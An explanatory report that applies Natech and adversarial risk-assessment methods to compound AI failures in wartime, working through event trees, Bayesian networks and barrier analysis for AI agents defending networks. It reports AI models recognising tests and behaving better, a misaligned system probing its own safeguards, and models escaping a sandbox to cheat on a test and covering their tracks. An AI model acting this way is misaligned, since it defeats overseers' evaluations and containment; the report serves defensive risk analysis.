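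Assessors can use an "aspect interaction matrix" for effects between pathways. The matrix is optional, but Wisakanto and colleagues include it in the protocol they recommend for a standard assessment. It looks like Gill and Malamud's matrix, except that its rows and columns are aspects of one AI system instead of hazards. An assessor could use it to record that strong reasoning is more dangerous in a system with privileged access. The matrix has no row for war, which appears instead on the severity scale. Border skirmishes are an example of level 2 on that scale, and nuclear war between major powers is an example of level 6. The workbook therefore prompts assessors to consider whether an AI system could cause a war, but not how a war would affect the system.

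The method also lists "propagation operators", or ways for a risk to spread. One of them, "compounding", covers harms that appear only when other problems also occur. An assessor can use it as a prompt to write another scenario, but usually has to judge the size of the effect without a formula.

Shared barriers get less attention. An assessor can include a failed safeguard in a pathway. But if a war drew staff away from monitoring, every pathway that relied on monitoring would become more dangerous at once, and the assessors would have to notice this and revise each one by hand. The final report card gives the highest risk level in each group of aspects rather than a total, so ten scenarios that share a failed barrier can look no worse than one.

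Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They suggest using Bayesian networks for clusters of related pathways and say the field crucially needs methods for modelling correlated failures across several AI systems.

### Scenario-based estimates

Another approach is to study fewer scenarios in more detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and compares this approach with Bayesian networks. It focuses on AI-assisted cyberattacks, some kinds of loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

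The main scenario-based method comes from Malcolm Murray and colleagues. They choose representative attacks based on the attacker, target and method. For each attack, they estimate how often someone tries it, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does. They start with historical data, then ask experts how an AI model with a given test score would change each estimate. A computer repeatedly samples from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage.

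This method shows how one condition, the availability of an AI model, changes the probability of an attack. Analysts could presumably use the same structure to compare misuse in wartime and peacetime. However, most current risk models treat their probabilities as independent. Jackson and colleagues say that this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software evade detection.

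The error can be large. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each succeeds half the time on average. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. But suppose the AI model is equally likely to be skilled, with an 80% chance of success at every step, or unskilled, with a 20% chance. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, but the whole attack succeeds 26% of the time.

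Correcting for correlations between the probabilities takes a lot of information, because five probabilities form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten probabilities form 45. Most of the models also represent a single point in time with a fixed set of defences, so an analyst who wanted to include a war that weakens those defences would have to build another version.

### A Bayesian network for war and AI failure

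A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows usually run from causes to effects. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. In an earlier paper, Jackson and different colleagues proposed using such networks to decide whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that calls for action, such as pausing a release. Their design includes defences as well as attacks, so it can represent a defence that fails. Touzet and colleagues sketch a simpler network that links misalignment, insufficient testing, adversarial attacks and harm.

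A small invented network can represent war's effect on both an AI failure and a barrier. One arrow runs from war to a serious misaligned action by an AI system, and another runs from war to the loss of the team that monitors the system. In the example, war breaks out in 10% of years, and the two failures are independent once we know whether a year has war.

| | War year | Peace year |
|---|---|---|
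| Chance of a serious misaligned action | 6% | 2% |
| Chance that monitoring is down | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of both | 3% | 0.1% |
| Contribution to the yearly average | 0.30% | 0.09% |

The chance of an unmonitored failure is 0.39% a year, and about three-quarters of that comes from war years. An analyst who ignored the shared cause would multiply the average chance of a misaligned action (2.4%) by the average chance that monitoring is down (9.5%) and get 0.23%, which is about 40% too low.

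The analyst can also use the network to compare remedies. If monitoring were as reliable in war as in peace, the total would fall to 0.12%. If war still disrupted monitoring but no longer made misaligned actions more likely, the total would fall only to 0.19%. With the other numbers unchanged, protecting the monitoring team remains the better choice if the team would otherwise be unavailable in more than 15% of war years. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that differences in rival models' estimates of total damage may matter less if the same measure helps most in all of them.

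Bayesian networks can represent joint causes and impedance, which Mignan and Wang's matrix could not. They can represent a joint cause, such as rain on a burnt slope, because the table has an entry for each combination of causes. Impedance is when one event makes another less likely. For example, if shelling were likely to shut down the data centre, the analyst would enter a lower chance of a misaligned action in war years.

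However, the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so a network in which war makes an AI failure more likely cannot also show that failure making war more likely. An analyst can get around this by splitting time into steps, so that a failure this month affects the chance of war next month, but every step needs more numbers. The tables also grow quickly as causes are added. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

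Those numbers would have to come mostly from experts, and the workshop's participants said few people know both AI and the relevant kind of threat. Some researchers have tried using language models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is partly circular, because the tool estimating the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. Even real experts would have little evidence for estimating the effect of war on misalignment, which so far rests only on argument.

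Touzet and colleagues also suggest copulas, formulas that set how strongly two failures tend to coincide. A copula could capture how failures bunch together in war years, but it could not by itself show whether protecting the monitoring team would help, because it does not represent what causes the failures.

### The nuclear industry's two kinds of analysis

Nuclear engineers use both deterministic and probabilistic analysis, as Touzet and colleagues explain. In the deterministic analysis, the engineers choose a limited number of severe accidents and show that the plant would survive them. For instance, they might assume that the cooling system suddenly breaks and that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The plant either passes or fails, and the engineers don't have to estimate how likely the accident is. In the probabilistic analysis, they use realistic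 assumptions and may cover thousands of scenarios. They estimate the chance of core damage, then of a radioactive release, and finally the harm to the public.

Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five fields mix the two approaches, though in different proportions. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, for example, does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification because nobody can verify them.

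Deterministic analysis is attractive for compound AI failures because it does not require estimating the probability of a war. Testers could assume that a war has removed the monitoring team and check whether the other safeguards still stop the system. But the analysis covers only the combinations that someone chooses, and assuming one extra failure is not enough when failures share a cause, as they did at Fukushima Daiichi. The later US rule that plants must plan for losing all AC power is a better model.

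Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can give strong deterministic guarantees for current AI systems, and call for research into systems whose safety people can verify. Engineers can use physics to predict how a reactor will respond to a broken pipe, but AI developers have no comparable way to predict how a model will respond to a new situation. This objection applies less to the equipment around a model, such as a network block or a power switch, which engineers can test in ordinary ways.

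They also compare seven techniques for building scenarios, including the bow-tie diagram but not the interaction matrix. A bow-tie diagram shows an accident's causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers on both sides. In their example, the accident is that people lose control of a powerful AI agent, and one barrier on the right is a coordinated international shutdown. A war between the countries that would have to coordinate could remove that barrier, and might also disrupt testing, which is a barrier on the left. A bow-tie diagram doesn't normally show that one event can disable barriers on both sides.

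### Insurance scenarios for events nobody has seen

Analysts can estimate probabilities only for events that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. The groups would repeat the process, and fewer possible catastrophes would remain unimagined.

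Their model is an exercise in which the US terrorism-insurance programme asked insurers in 2024 to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. With these details, an insurer can work out which of its customers' buildings and employees would be exposed.

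Carpenter and colleagues begin the mathematics with a standard insurance formula. If N is the number of catastrophes in a period and Z is the loss from each, the total loss is:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

In the simplest version of the model, catastrophes happen at random at a constant average rate, and each loss is independent of the others. If they happen once every ten years and cost $20 billion each, on average, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. This version cannot represent one catastrophe making another more likely or destroying the defences against it. Carpenter and colleagues use it as a starting point and note that far more complicated models are possible.

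The stories are more flexible than this formula. A writer could set an AI failure in a city where shelling has cut off the power, just as the Atlanta scenario fixed the wind. The underwriters' estimate would then include any superadditive harm. To measure that extra harm, they would also need estimates for the AI failure alone and the shelling alone. The analysis would still include the combination only if a writer thought of it.

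### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model and estimate systemic risks. The modelling requirement, in Measure 3.3, applies to providers of the most advanced models. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and experts have not agreed on what they are. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit also leave most of the method open.

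A developer could probably meet the modelling requirement with a risk model that treats misalignment, misuse and war as independent, since most current models do. Chemical plant operators were in a similar position after the Seveso III Directive, when they had to assess Natech risk with little guidance.

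## What changes when the hazard is an adversary or an AI that adapts?

Engineers developed the Natech methods for hazards, such as floods, that don't react to people. An attacker, by contrast, may look for the weakest dike and wait to strike until an earthquake has emptied the fire crews' water tanks. AI systems add a further difficulty, because developers keep changing them and a system that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Some of the methods fail under these conditions, while others only need new numbers.

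### Malicious acts and the interaction matrix

Gill and Malamud sort events into natural hazards, human activities such as mining, and technological failures. They define human activities as non-malicious and technological failures as unintentional or negligent. Misalignment would fit among the technological failures, because developers don't intend it. The framework has no category for misuse or for deliberate attacks in a war.

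The gap is narrower than it sounds. In the example of a bomb beside a dam, the framework covers every step after the explosion. An analyst could add a row for attacks to the matrix and fill in much of it with ordinary engineering, because the bomber's motives affect only the row's inputs, not what a given bomb does to concrete.

The column for attacks is harder to fill in because its cells would record how an earthquake, a power cut or a war affects the chance of an attack, and that depends on what the attackers want and know. An analyst can still use the column as a checklist, but any probabilities in it will be unreliable.

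An adversary can also deliberately combine failures that would otherwise coincide only by chance. Suppose a refinery's fire pumps are out of service on 1% of days. A fire with an unrelated cause has a 1% chance of starting on one of those days, but a saboteur who has seen the maintenance schedule can choose such a day, which raises the chance to 100%. An analyst who multiplied the probability of a fire by the probability of a pump outage, as if the two were unrelated, would underestimate the chance of both happening together by a factor of 100.

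*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches some minimum, p. A patient attacker sets p high, waits longer and succeeds more often. The chance that an attack succeeds therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, which the defender can't observe.

### How protecting one target moves the attack

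After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US national laboratories proposed using PRA to assess terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security came to rely on this formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

One formula for the risk of an attack multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it does). It closely resembles the Natech chain of probabilities. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula leaves out correlations among the three factors and can't show how best to divide a budget for defence.

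In a hypothetical example, an attacker will strike one of two fuel depots this year. An attack has a 50% chance of success at depot A and a 40% chance at depot B, and a successful attack on either costs $100 million. The owner can afford to lower these chances by a total of 40 percentage points across the two depots.

| Reduction bought | Success at A | Success at B | Expected loss if the attacker stays with A | Expected loss if the attacker picks the weaker depot |
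|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | $50 million | $50 million |
| 40 points at A | 10% | 40% | $10 million | $40 million |
| 20 points at each | 30% | 20% | $30 million | $30 million |
| 25 points at A, 15 at B | 25% | 25% | $25 million | $25 million |

An analyst who treats the attack on A as a fixed probability will recommend spending everything there and expect to save $40 million. But the attacker moves to B, so the owner saves only $10 million. The analyst would be right if the hazard were a flood that could reach only A.

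Attackers may use the analysis itself. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker learns the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they look too difficult, and chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might adopt the defender's estimate of which attack is most likely to succeed. The estimate would then come true even if the experts had picked it at random.

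Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because past data can also mislead. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who has records of two kinds of attack but doesn't know that some of the attackers were better trained:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
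| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Within each group of attackers, attack B is about twice as likely to succeed as attack A. A's overall success rate is still four times B's, because the elite attackers mostly chose A. The defender sees only the overall rates, in the bottom row, and concludes that A is more likely to succeed. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

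The paper responded to an earlier defence of the formula by Ezell and colleagues, who had argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, for terrorists as for earthquakes. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answer that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the general claim, but invented examples can't show how often the formula has led the department to protect the wrong target.

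### Planning for an attacker who chooses

One reply is to model the attacker's choice instead of guessing its probability. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, describe a calculation with three moves. The defender chooses what to protect, the attacker makes the most damaging attack on what remains, and the defender then runs the damaged system as cheaply as possible:

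Loss = min (over defences) max (over attacks) min (over ways to run the system) of cost

The depot example involves only the first two moves. The last row of the table shows the best defence, in which both depots are equally weak, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between them.

The calculation finds the best set of defences as a whole, which may differ from the top sites on a ranked list. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town buying bomb-disposal trucks. It would put a single truck at the most central station, but with two trucks it might use two other stations and leave the central one without a truck.

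These models assume that the attacker knows how the whole system works. Brown and colleagues call this prudent, since an attacker who knows less can't do more damage. They also found that public sources often contained everything needed to plan a devastating attack. They advise civilian planners to prepare for what is possible instead of what experts judge likely.

Preparing for a well-informed attacker has a price, as another of Brown and Cox's examples shows. An attacker can carry out one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and a success kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from either plan to 200,000. Before attacking, the attacker may be able to find out whether a plan would work. If both would work, the attacker chooses A. Brown and Cox's numbers imply these expected deaths:

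| Defence | Attacker can learn nothing more | Attacker can check plan B | Attacker can check both plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, so the whole budget goes to defending against it. Brown and Cox would instead split the budget, because that gives the fewest expected deaths in the worst case. Splitting it limits expected deaths to 144,000 whatever the attacker can learn, but if the attacker can learn nothing, expected deaths are twice as high as they would be if the whole budget went to defending against plan B.

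Brown and Cox also suggest that the risk is lowest when the attacker can check both plans, because an attacker who finds that neither would work, as happens 28% of the time, may not attack. But by the same numbers, letting the attacker check both plans makes attacks rarer while raising the chance of a successful one to 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can learn nothing.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) described an unsettled debate over these models. Nobody had developed full game-theoretic models for problems of realistic complexity, and some experts still defended PRA for narrowly defined attacks. The review found that the department's methods were adequate for decisions about natural disasters but not yet for any other risk. It also warned that analysts overstate the value of a defence if they ignore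 an attacker's ability to switch targets, and understate it if they ignore deterrence.

Some of the difficulty comes more from rarity than from malice. The National Research Council describes how an earthquake could breach the levees of California's Sacramento–San Joaquin delta and let in salt water. Southern California might then lose a major source of fresh water for nine months. This scenario involves no attacker, but it is still hard to analyze because there are no adequate records of such an event.

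A state's armed forces may be easier to model than terrorists, because many follow written doctrine and practise it. The start of a war is harder to predict. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military early-warning project in which simple models came close to the 80% accuracy target, largely by assuming that the recent past would continue. A model that relies only on the recent past will miss every new war. This is another reason for analysts of compound AI failures to assume that a war occurs, as in a deterministic analysis, rather than estimate its probability.

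The second half of a Natech calculation remains much more useful when the hazard is an adversary. The National Research Council points out that engineers use much the same techniques to study damage from wind and shaking as from blasts and vehicle impacts. If saboteurs had caused the station blackout at Fukushima Daiichi, the fuel would have overheated for the same reason. An attacker therefore invalidates the fixed yearly frequency at the start of the calculation, but changes only the inputs to the later steps. Those inputs can change a lot, because the attacker may strike when a tank is weakest or when the most people are nearby.

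Fault trees also still work, but the probabilities combine differently. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compares them with attack trees, which trace the steps of an attack in the same way. Suppose either of two faults can disable a system, with independent probabilities of 10% and 20%. In a fault tree, the combined probability is 10% + 20% − 2%, or 28%. In an attack tree it is 20%, because the attacker chooses the route more likely to succeed. If the attacker can try both routes, the probability is 28% again.

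The opposite problem arises when several things must fail together, because an attacker can cause all the failures deliberately. Three independent backups that each fail 1% of the time will all fail by chance once in a million attempts, but an attacker with three teams can disable all three. The analyst therefore needs to know what resources such an attack would require and who has them.

### When safety and security measures affect each other

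Safety engineers try to prevent unintended failures, and security engineers try to prevent malicious attacks. Misalignment is mainly a safety problem, while misuse and war are mainly security problems. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) compares methods that deal with both. Kolb and colleagues summarise four relations that the survey identified between safety and security measures. The AI examples here are hypothetical.

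| Relation | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | A safety measure needs a security measure in order to work, or the reverse. | A monitor can catch a misaligned agent only if intruders can't alter the records it reads. |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure taken for one purpose also helps the other. | An agent without internet access can do less damage by mistake, and less damage if criminals take it over. |
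| Antagonism | A measure that helps one purpose harms the other. | A hospital lets any employee switch off its AI system. Staff can stop a malfunction quickly, but a saboteur can also stop a system that is working. |
| Independence | Neither measure affects the other. | A developer trains a model to admit when it is unsure about a drug dose, and fits stronger locks to its data centre. |

The standard example of antagonism is a locked door, which keeps out burglars but traps people in a fire. The conflict is worst in a compound event, when the fire and the burglary happen together. An attacker can also get past the defence against one event by causing the other, for example by setting off a fire alarm that releases the locks.

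A better design can sometimes remove the conflict. Many fire exits open from the inside but stay locked from the outside. The hospital could let any employee pause the AI system for ten minutes and require two people to keep it off for longer. But someone has to notice the conflict first, and a safety team that works separately from the security team may miss it.

Kolb and colleagues reviewed 14 ways of modelling safety and security together, including combined fault and attack trees and Bayesian networks. None of them introduced a new element to represent interactions between safety and security, or a new measure of the trade-offs. Kolb and colleagues conclude that these interactions are still poorly understood. An analyst can still include them in a barrier analysis without changing the method, by giving each barrier one probability of failure in an accident and another in an attack.

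### AI systems that change

PRA depends on listing the main ways a system can fail before it fails. Jackson and colleagues say this works for engineered systems with well-understood parts and operating limits. It works poorly for language models because people use them for an enormous range of tasks and their errors can look like correct answers. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

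This makes PRA less reliable, but still useful. An assessor can still estimate the risk from each pathway on the list, but the total leaves out any pathway nobody thought of. Chemical engineers have the same problem to a lesser degree. Arkema's team left the flood off its list, although the site was on a flood map. Assessors of a new AI capability may have no comparable record of hazards to check.

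Developers also retrain their models and replace them within months. Records of damaged tanks stay useful for decades because new tanks resemble old ones, but a failure rate measured on one AI model may not hold for the next. But testers can repeat an AI test far more easily than anyone can flood a refinery. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, which could take a few hours with a language model. Frequent replacement therefore changes the failure rates used in the analysis but not the method, provided that testers measure each version again and the trials resemble real use.

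The provision about real use is hard to meet for a war, because war changes what people ask of a system and who tries to tamper with it. Comparisons with the past will also become harder. Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will find fewer attacks made without it. Analysts will then lack a baseline for estimating how much difference AI makes.

A capable misaligned system might also search for gaps in its own safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the threat, vulnerability and consequence formula to AI, but only as a rough guide, and cites Cox's criticisms of the formula. It notes that AI can affect all three factors at once and can make threat and vulnerability harder to separate. For example, poor oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability that could allow the system itself to become a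 threat.

In that case the system counts as an attacker in the analysis, and Brown and Cox's objections to fixed probabilities apply to misalignment too. Safeguards that fail independently in accidents may give much less protection against a system that can test each one and wait until several are down. Analysts could respond as they would to a human attacker, by assuming a certain level of ability and working out the worst the system could do. But this covers only the actions they can imagine, and a system more capable than they are might find others.

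### Tests that a model can recognise

A fragility curve needs a measure of intensity and a test object that behaves as it would in a real event. There is no scale comparable to ground acceleration for the pressures on an AI model. A language model may also pick up clues that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, whereas a tank on a shaking table responds as it would in an earthquake.

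Concern that models can recognize tests was widespread in 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this ability complicates both safety evaluation and governance. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised the same concern, as well as the risk that developers will tailor their models to well-known tests.

The effect on a measured failure rate is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let q be the probability that a model does something harmful when it does not recognise a test, and r the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, then:

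Measured failure rate = (1 − r) × q

Suppose q is 10%. If the model recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 5%, and if it recognises 90% of them, the measured rate is 1%. A developer who sees the rate fall from 5% to 1% between two versions can't tell whether the new version is safer or only better at spotting tests. Running more tests doesn't help, because even 10,000 tests would give a precise estimate of 1%, a tenth of the true rate.

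The developer could try to correct for this by estimating r, but small errors matter when r is high. If the measured rate is 1% and r is somewhere between 85% and 95%, q could be from about 7% to 20%. The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. If the tests with the most dangerous tasks are the easiest to recognise, the correction will be too small for those tasks.

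Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the 2026 hacking incidents, some treated real companies as part of an exercise. A test result therefore depends on what the model infers about its situation, which testers can influence but not fully control.

More realistic tests would lower r, and Jackson and colleagues welcome a move towards open-ended evaluations that resemble real conditions. Developers can also watch for failures in actual use, although the first observation of a catastrophic failure may come too late. Before a war, neither approach gives much information about how an AI would behave in one.

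Engineers cannot use a fragility curve to predict what a model will do if the model can recognise its tests and change its behaviour. They can still draw one for the equipment around the model, such as a data centre's power supply.

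## How would a Natech-style assessment of a compound AI failure work?

Suppose a country uses AI agents to defend part of its government and hospital networks. The agents install security fixes, monitor traffic and can disconnect any computer that looks infected. A dispute with a neighbouring state then grows into a crisis. The neighbour's hackers attack the networks, and fighting may follow.

An assessor wants to know how often the agents will fail badly when nobody can stop them, and what the government could do about it. The assessor follows the same steps an engineer would for a refinery on a floodplain. The probabilities in the example are invented.

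### Setting the boundary

The assessor includes the agents, the networks they defend, the government team that supervises them and the company that supplies the AI model. The causes of the crisis are outside the boundary, and so is the damage that the neighbour's hackers do by themselves. Three events need exact definitions:

- A crisis is a confrontation with another state that involves cyberattacks and has led to fighting or could do so.
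- A serious AI failure is an action by the agents that nobody in charge intended and that disrupts an essential service. For example, the agents might mistake a hospital's nightly backup for data theft and disconnect the hospital.
- The response fails if the supervisors have not stopped the agents and restored the service within an hour.

Without the time limit, nearly every response would count as a success, because someone would eventually shut the agents down. The definition of an AI failure includes tampering that leads the agents to pursue the wrong aims, but not hackers taking control of the agents, because that is misuse without misalignment.

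An agent that struck back at a computer in the neighbouring state could also make the crisis worse. An event tree runs in one direction and can't show this feedback, so the assessor has to record it as a gap.

### Which barriers the crisis weakens

For each safety barrier, the assessor asks what it needs in order to work and whether the crisis would take that away.

| Barrier | What it needs | Likely effect of the crisis |
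|---|---|---|
| Tests of each new version of the agents | Several days and a copy of the network | The team installs urgent updates after a few hours of testing, or none. |
| Staff who watch the agents | Rested people with time to look | Staff work long shifts, and some leave to deal with other attacks. |
| An order to stop the agents | A working line to someone with authority | Attackers disrupt the line, or the official is in another meeting. |
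| Help from the model's developer | An internet link and free engineers | The link is down, or many customers ask for help at once. |
| Limits on which computers the agents can reach | Correct settings | The limits still work, unless someone relaxes them to speed up the defence. |

The first barrier affects how often the agents fail. The next three make up the response, which can become unreliable even if none of them fails completely. Suppose someone has to notice the failure, reach a person with authority, and cut the agents off. If each step works 96.5% of the time, the whole response works 90% of the time, but only about half the time if the crisis lowers each step to 79%.

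Necci and Krausmann's rule for event trees is that a barrier can't help contain a failure caused by its own loss. For example, if the agents went wrong because they had lost their link to the developer, the developer couldn't help stop them. The figure for failed responses in a crisis has to allow for such cases.

### The event tree

In the example, a crisis occurs in 5% of years. A serious AI failure has a yearly probability of 0.02 without a crisis and 0.10 with one. The response fails with probability 0.1 without a crisis and 0.5 with one. Multiplying along each branch, as in the Natech formula, gives six outcomes:

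| Crisis? | Serious AI failure? | Response | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | 0.95 × 0.98 | 0.9310 |
| No | Yes | Works | 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.0171 |
| No | Yes | Fails | 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.0019 |
| Yes | No | – | 0.05 × 0.90 | 0.0450 |
| Yes | Yes | Works | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Yes | Yes | Fails | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.0025 |

An assessor who treated the three events as independent would use the ordinary figures throughout and estimate that a crisis, an AI failure and a failed response occur together 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The tree gives 0.0025, or once in 400 years. This is 25 times as high because the crisis makes the AI failure and the failed response each five times as likely.

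The total number of uncontained failures rises less, from 0.0020 a year to 0.0044, because most years have no crisis. But 57% of those failures now fall in the 5% of years with a crisis, so a government that judged its agents by their record in years without one would miss more than half of the failures.

The 5% chance of a crisis is hard to defend, since nobody can forecast crises reliably. An assessor can leave it out and compare the chance of an uncontained failure in a year without a crisis (0.2%) to the chance in a year with one (5%).

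The tree counts every uncontained failure as equally bad. If such a failure did three times as much harm in a crisis as at other times, perhaps because the hospitals were full of wounded people, crisis years would account for 80% of the expected harm.

### Which single change helps most

The assessor can now change one number at a time and recalculate the total.

| Change | Uncontained failures per year | Reduction |
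|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0044 | – |
| Halve AI failures in years without a crisis | 0.00345 | 22% |
| Halve failed responses in years without a crisis | 0.00345 | 22% |
| Halve the number of crises | 0.0032 | 27% |
| Halve AI failures in a crisis | 0.00315 | 28% |
| Halve failed responses in a crisis | 0.00315 | 28% |
| Keep AI failures at their ordinary rate (0.02) in a crisis | 0.0024 | 45% |
| Keep failed responses at their ordinary rate (0.1) in a crisis | 0.0024 | 45% |

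The last two changes lower the total equally, and by more than the other changes. Even a perfect response in every ordinary year would lower it slightly less, to 0.0025. Preventing all crises would lower it to 0.0020, but a network team can't do that.

The tie depends on the 0.10, the least supported number. The claim that conflict makes misaligned systems more common so far rests only on arguments. Protecting the response saves more than protecting the agents if the true figure is below 0.10, and less if it is above. Protecting the response looks like the safer choice because it would save 0.0004 a year even if crises had no effect on the agents.

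In that case, though, the government would do better to work on ordinary years, where halving the failed responses would save 0.00095. Protecting the crisis response would save more only if the agents' failure rate in a crisis is above about 0.05. An assessor with time to improve one estimate should probably choose that failure rate.

### Shutting down before the crisis

Chemical plants reduce their risk by shutting down before a storm arrives. Operators in the Gulf of Mexico emptied pipelines before Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. The storms broke many pipelines, but far fewer leaked, which *Natech Risk Assessment and Management* (Krausmann, Cruz and Salzano, 2017) attributes to operators having emptied them.

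Early shutdown works only if the warning comes before the time needed to shut down has run out. A plant gets a few seconds to a few minutes of warning of an earthquake, but closing the safety valves on an ordinary storage tank takes about ten minutes. A river flood usually gives hours or days of warning, which is enough to shut down a whole plant. AI agents can stop within seconds, but people need time to take over their work. If the handover takes three days, the government could complete it before an ultimatum that expires in a week, but not before a surprise attack.

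A shutdown would change the 0.10 in the example. If the government switched the agents off before every crisis, only the 0.0019 failures in ordinary years would remain.

The nearest AI counterpart is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft would bar Microsoft's own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Microsoft planned six weeks of public consultation before using the code in training, according to 凤凰网's *微软公布AI控制行为准则* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report.

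Such a rule would lower the chance of a failed response by making a stop order more likely to work, but it wouldn't specify when to give the order. Necci and Krausmann advise plant operators to write down the exact conditions that start a procedure, who does what, and how long each action takes. The government in the example would have to do the same for its agents.

Switching off the AI agents that defend a network during an attack could easily backfire. With the agents running, a crisis carries a 5% chance of an uncontained AI failure (0.10 × 0.5). If switching them off raises the chance of an equally harmful break-in by more than 5 percentage points, the government should leave them on. False alarms weaken the case for shutdown. If only one in four shutdowns is followed by a crisis, and every shutdown adds the same break-in risk, the threshold falls to 1.25 points. An enemy could also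 fake the signs of a crisis, or forge the shutdown order, to get the agents switched off.

A partial shutdown may therefore be better. Before a hurricane, plants send most people home and keep a small "ride-out crew" to secure the site. The government could likewise keep a few agents running, but only to recommend actions. It could also cancel passwords that the agents don't need, much as the operators emptied the pipelines. That would limit the harm from a failure, but the AI safety rules of 2026 include no obvious equivalent.

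Restarting is also risky. Necci and Krausmann warn that a disaster can leave hidden damage and tired, distracted staff, and they tell operators to inspect equipment before starting it up. After a crisis, the team would need to check whether anyone had altered the agents' instructions or data. Officials who wanted the agents back quickly might be tempted to skip this check.

### Passive safeguards

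A passive safeguard works without power, staff or a signal. For instance, a flexible steel pipe lets a large tank move in an earthquake without tearing the pipe connection. The closest equivalent in the example is the fixed limit on which computers the agents can reach.

Such a limit would reduce the chance of a failed response both in years with a crisis and in years without one, while most other measures help in only one of the two. If it stopped half of the failures that the supervisors missed, the total would fall to 0.0022, which is lower than with either of the two changes that tied for first place.

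AI developers already use limits of this kind, but software is a weaker barrier than concrete. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. They did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that about 700 agents had taken part and that some had tried to cover their tracks. Unlike a flood, a capable agent may look for gaps in the barrier that contains it, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a limit will hold because it held in the last test.

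Passive safeguards can also do harm by working as designed. Suppose the agents' passwords expire every day unless a supervisor renews them. Normally, this stops a runaway agent within a day. In a crisis, supervisors might be unable to log in, and the whole defence would shut down when the passwords expired. Similarly, the cooling valves in Fukushima's Unit 1 closed when their control circuit lost power. For each such safeguard, the designers have to decide whether "off" is the safe state during an attack.

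Fixed limits can also stop the agents from doing necessary work. If hospitals moved their records to emergency servers during the crisis, the limits might prevent the agents from protecting those records. Someone would then be under pressure to lift the limits altogether, and would probably do it in a hurry.

### Keeping hazardous units apart

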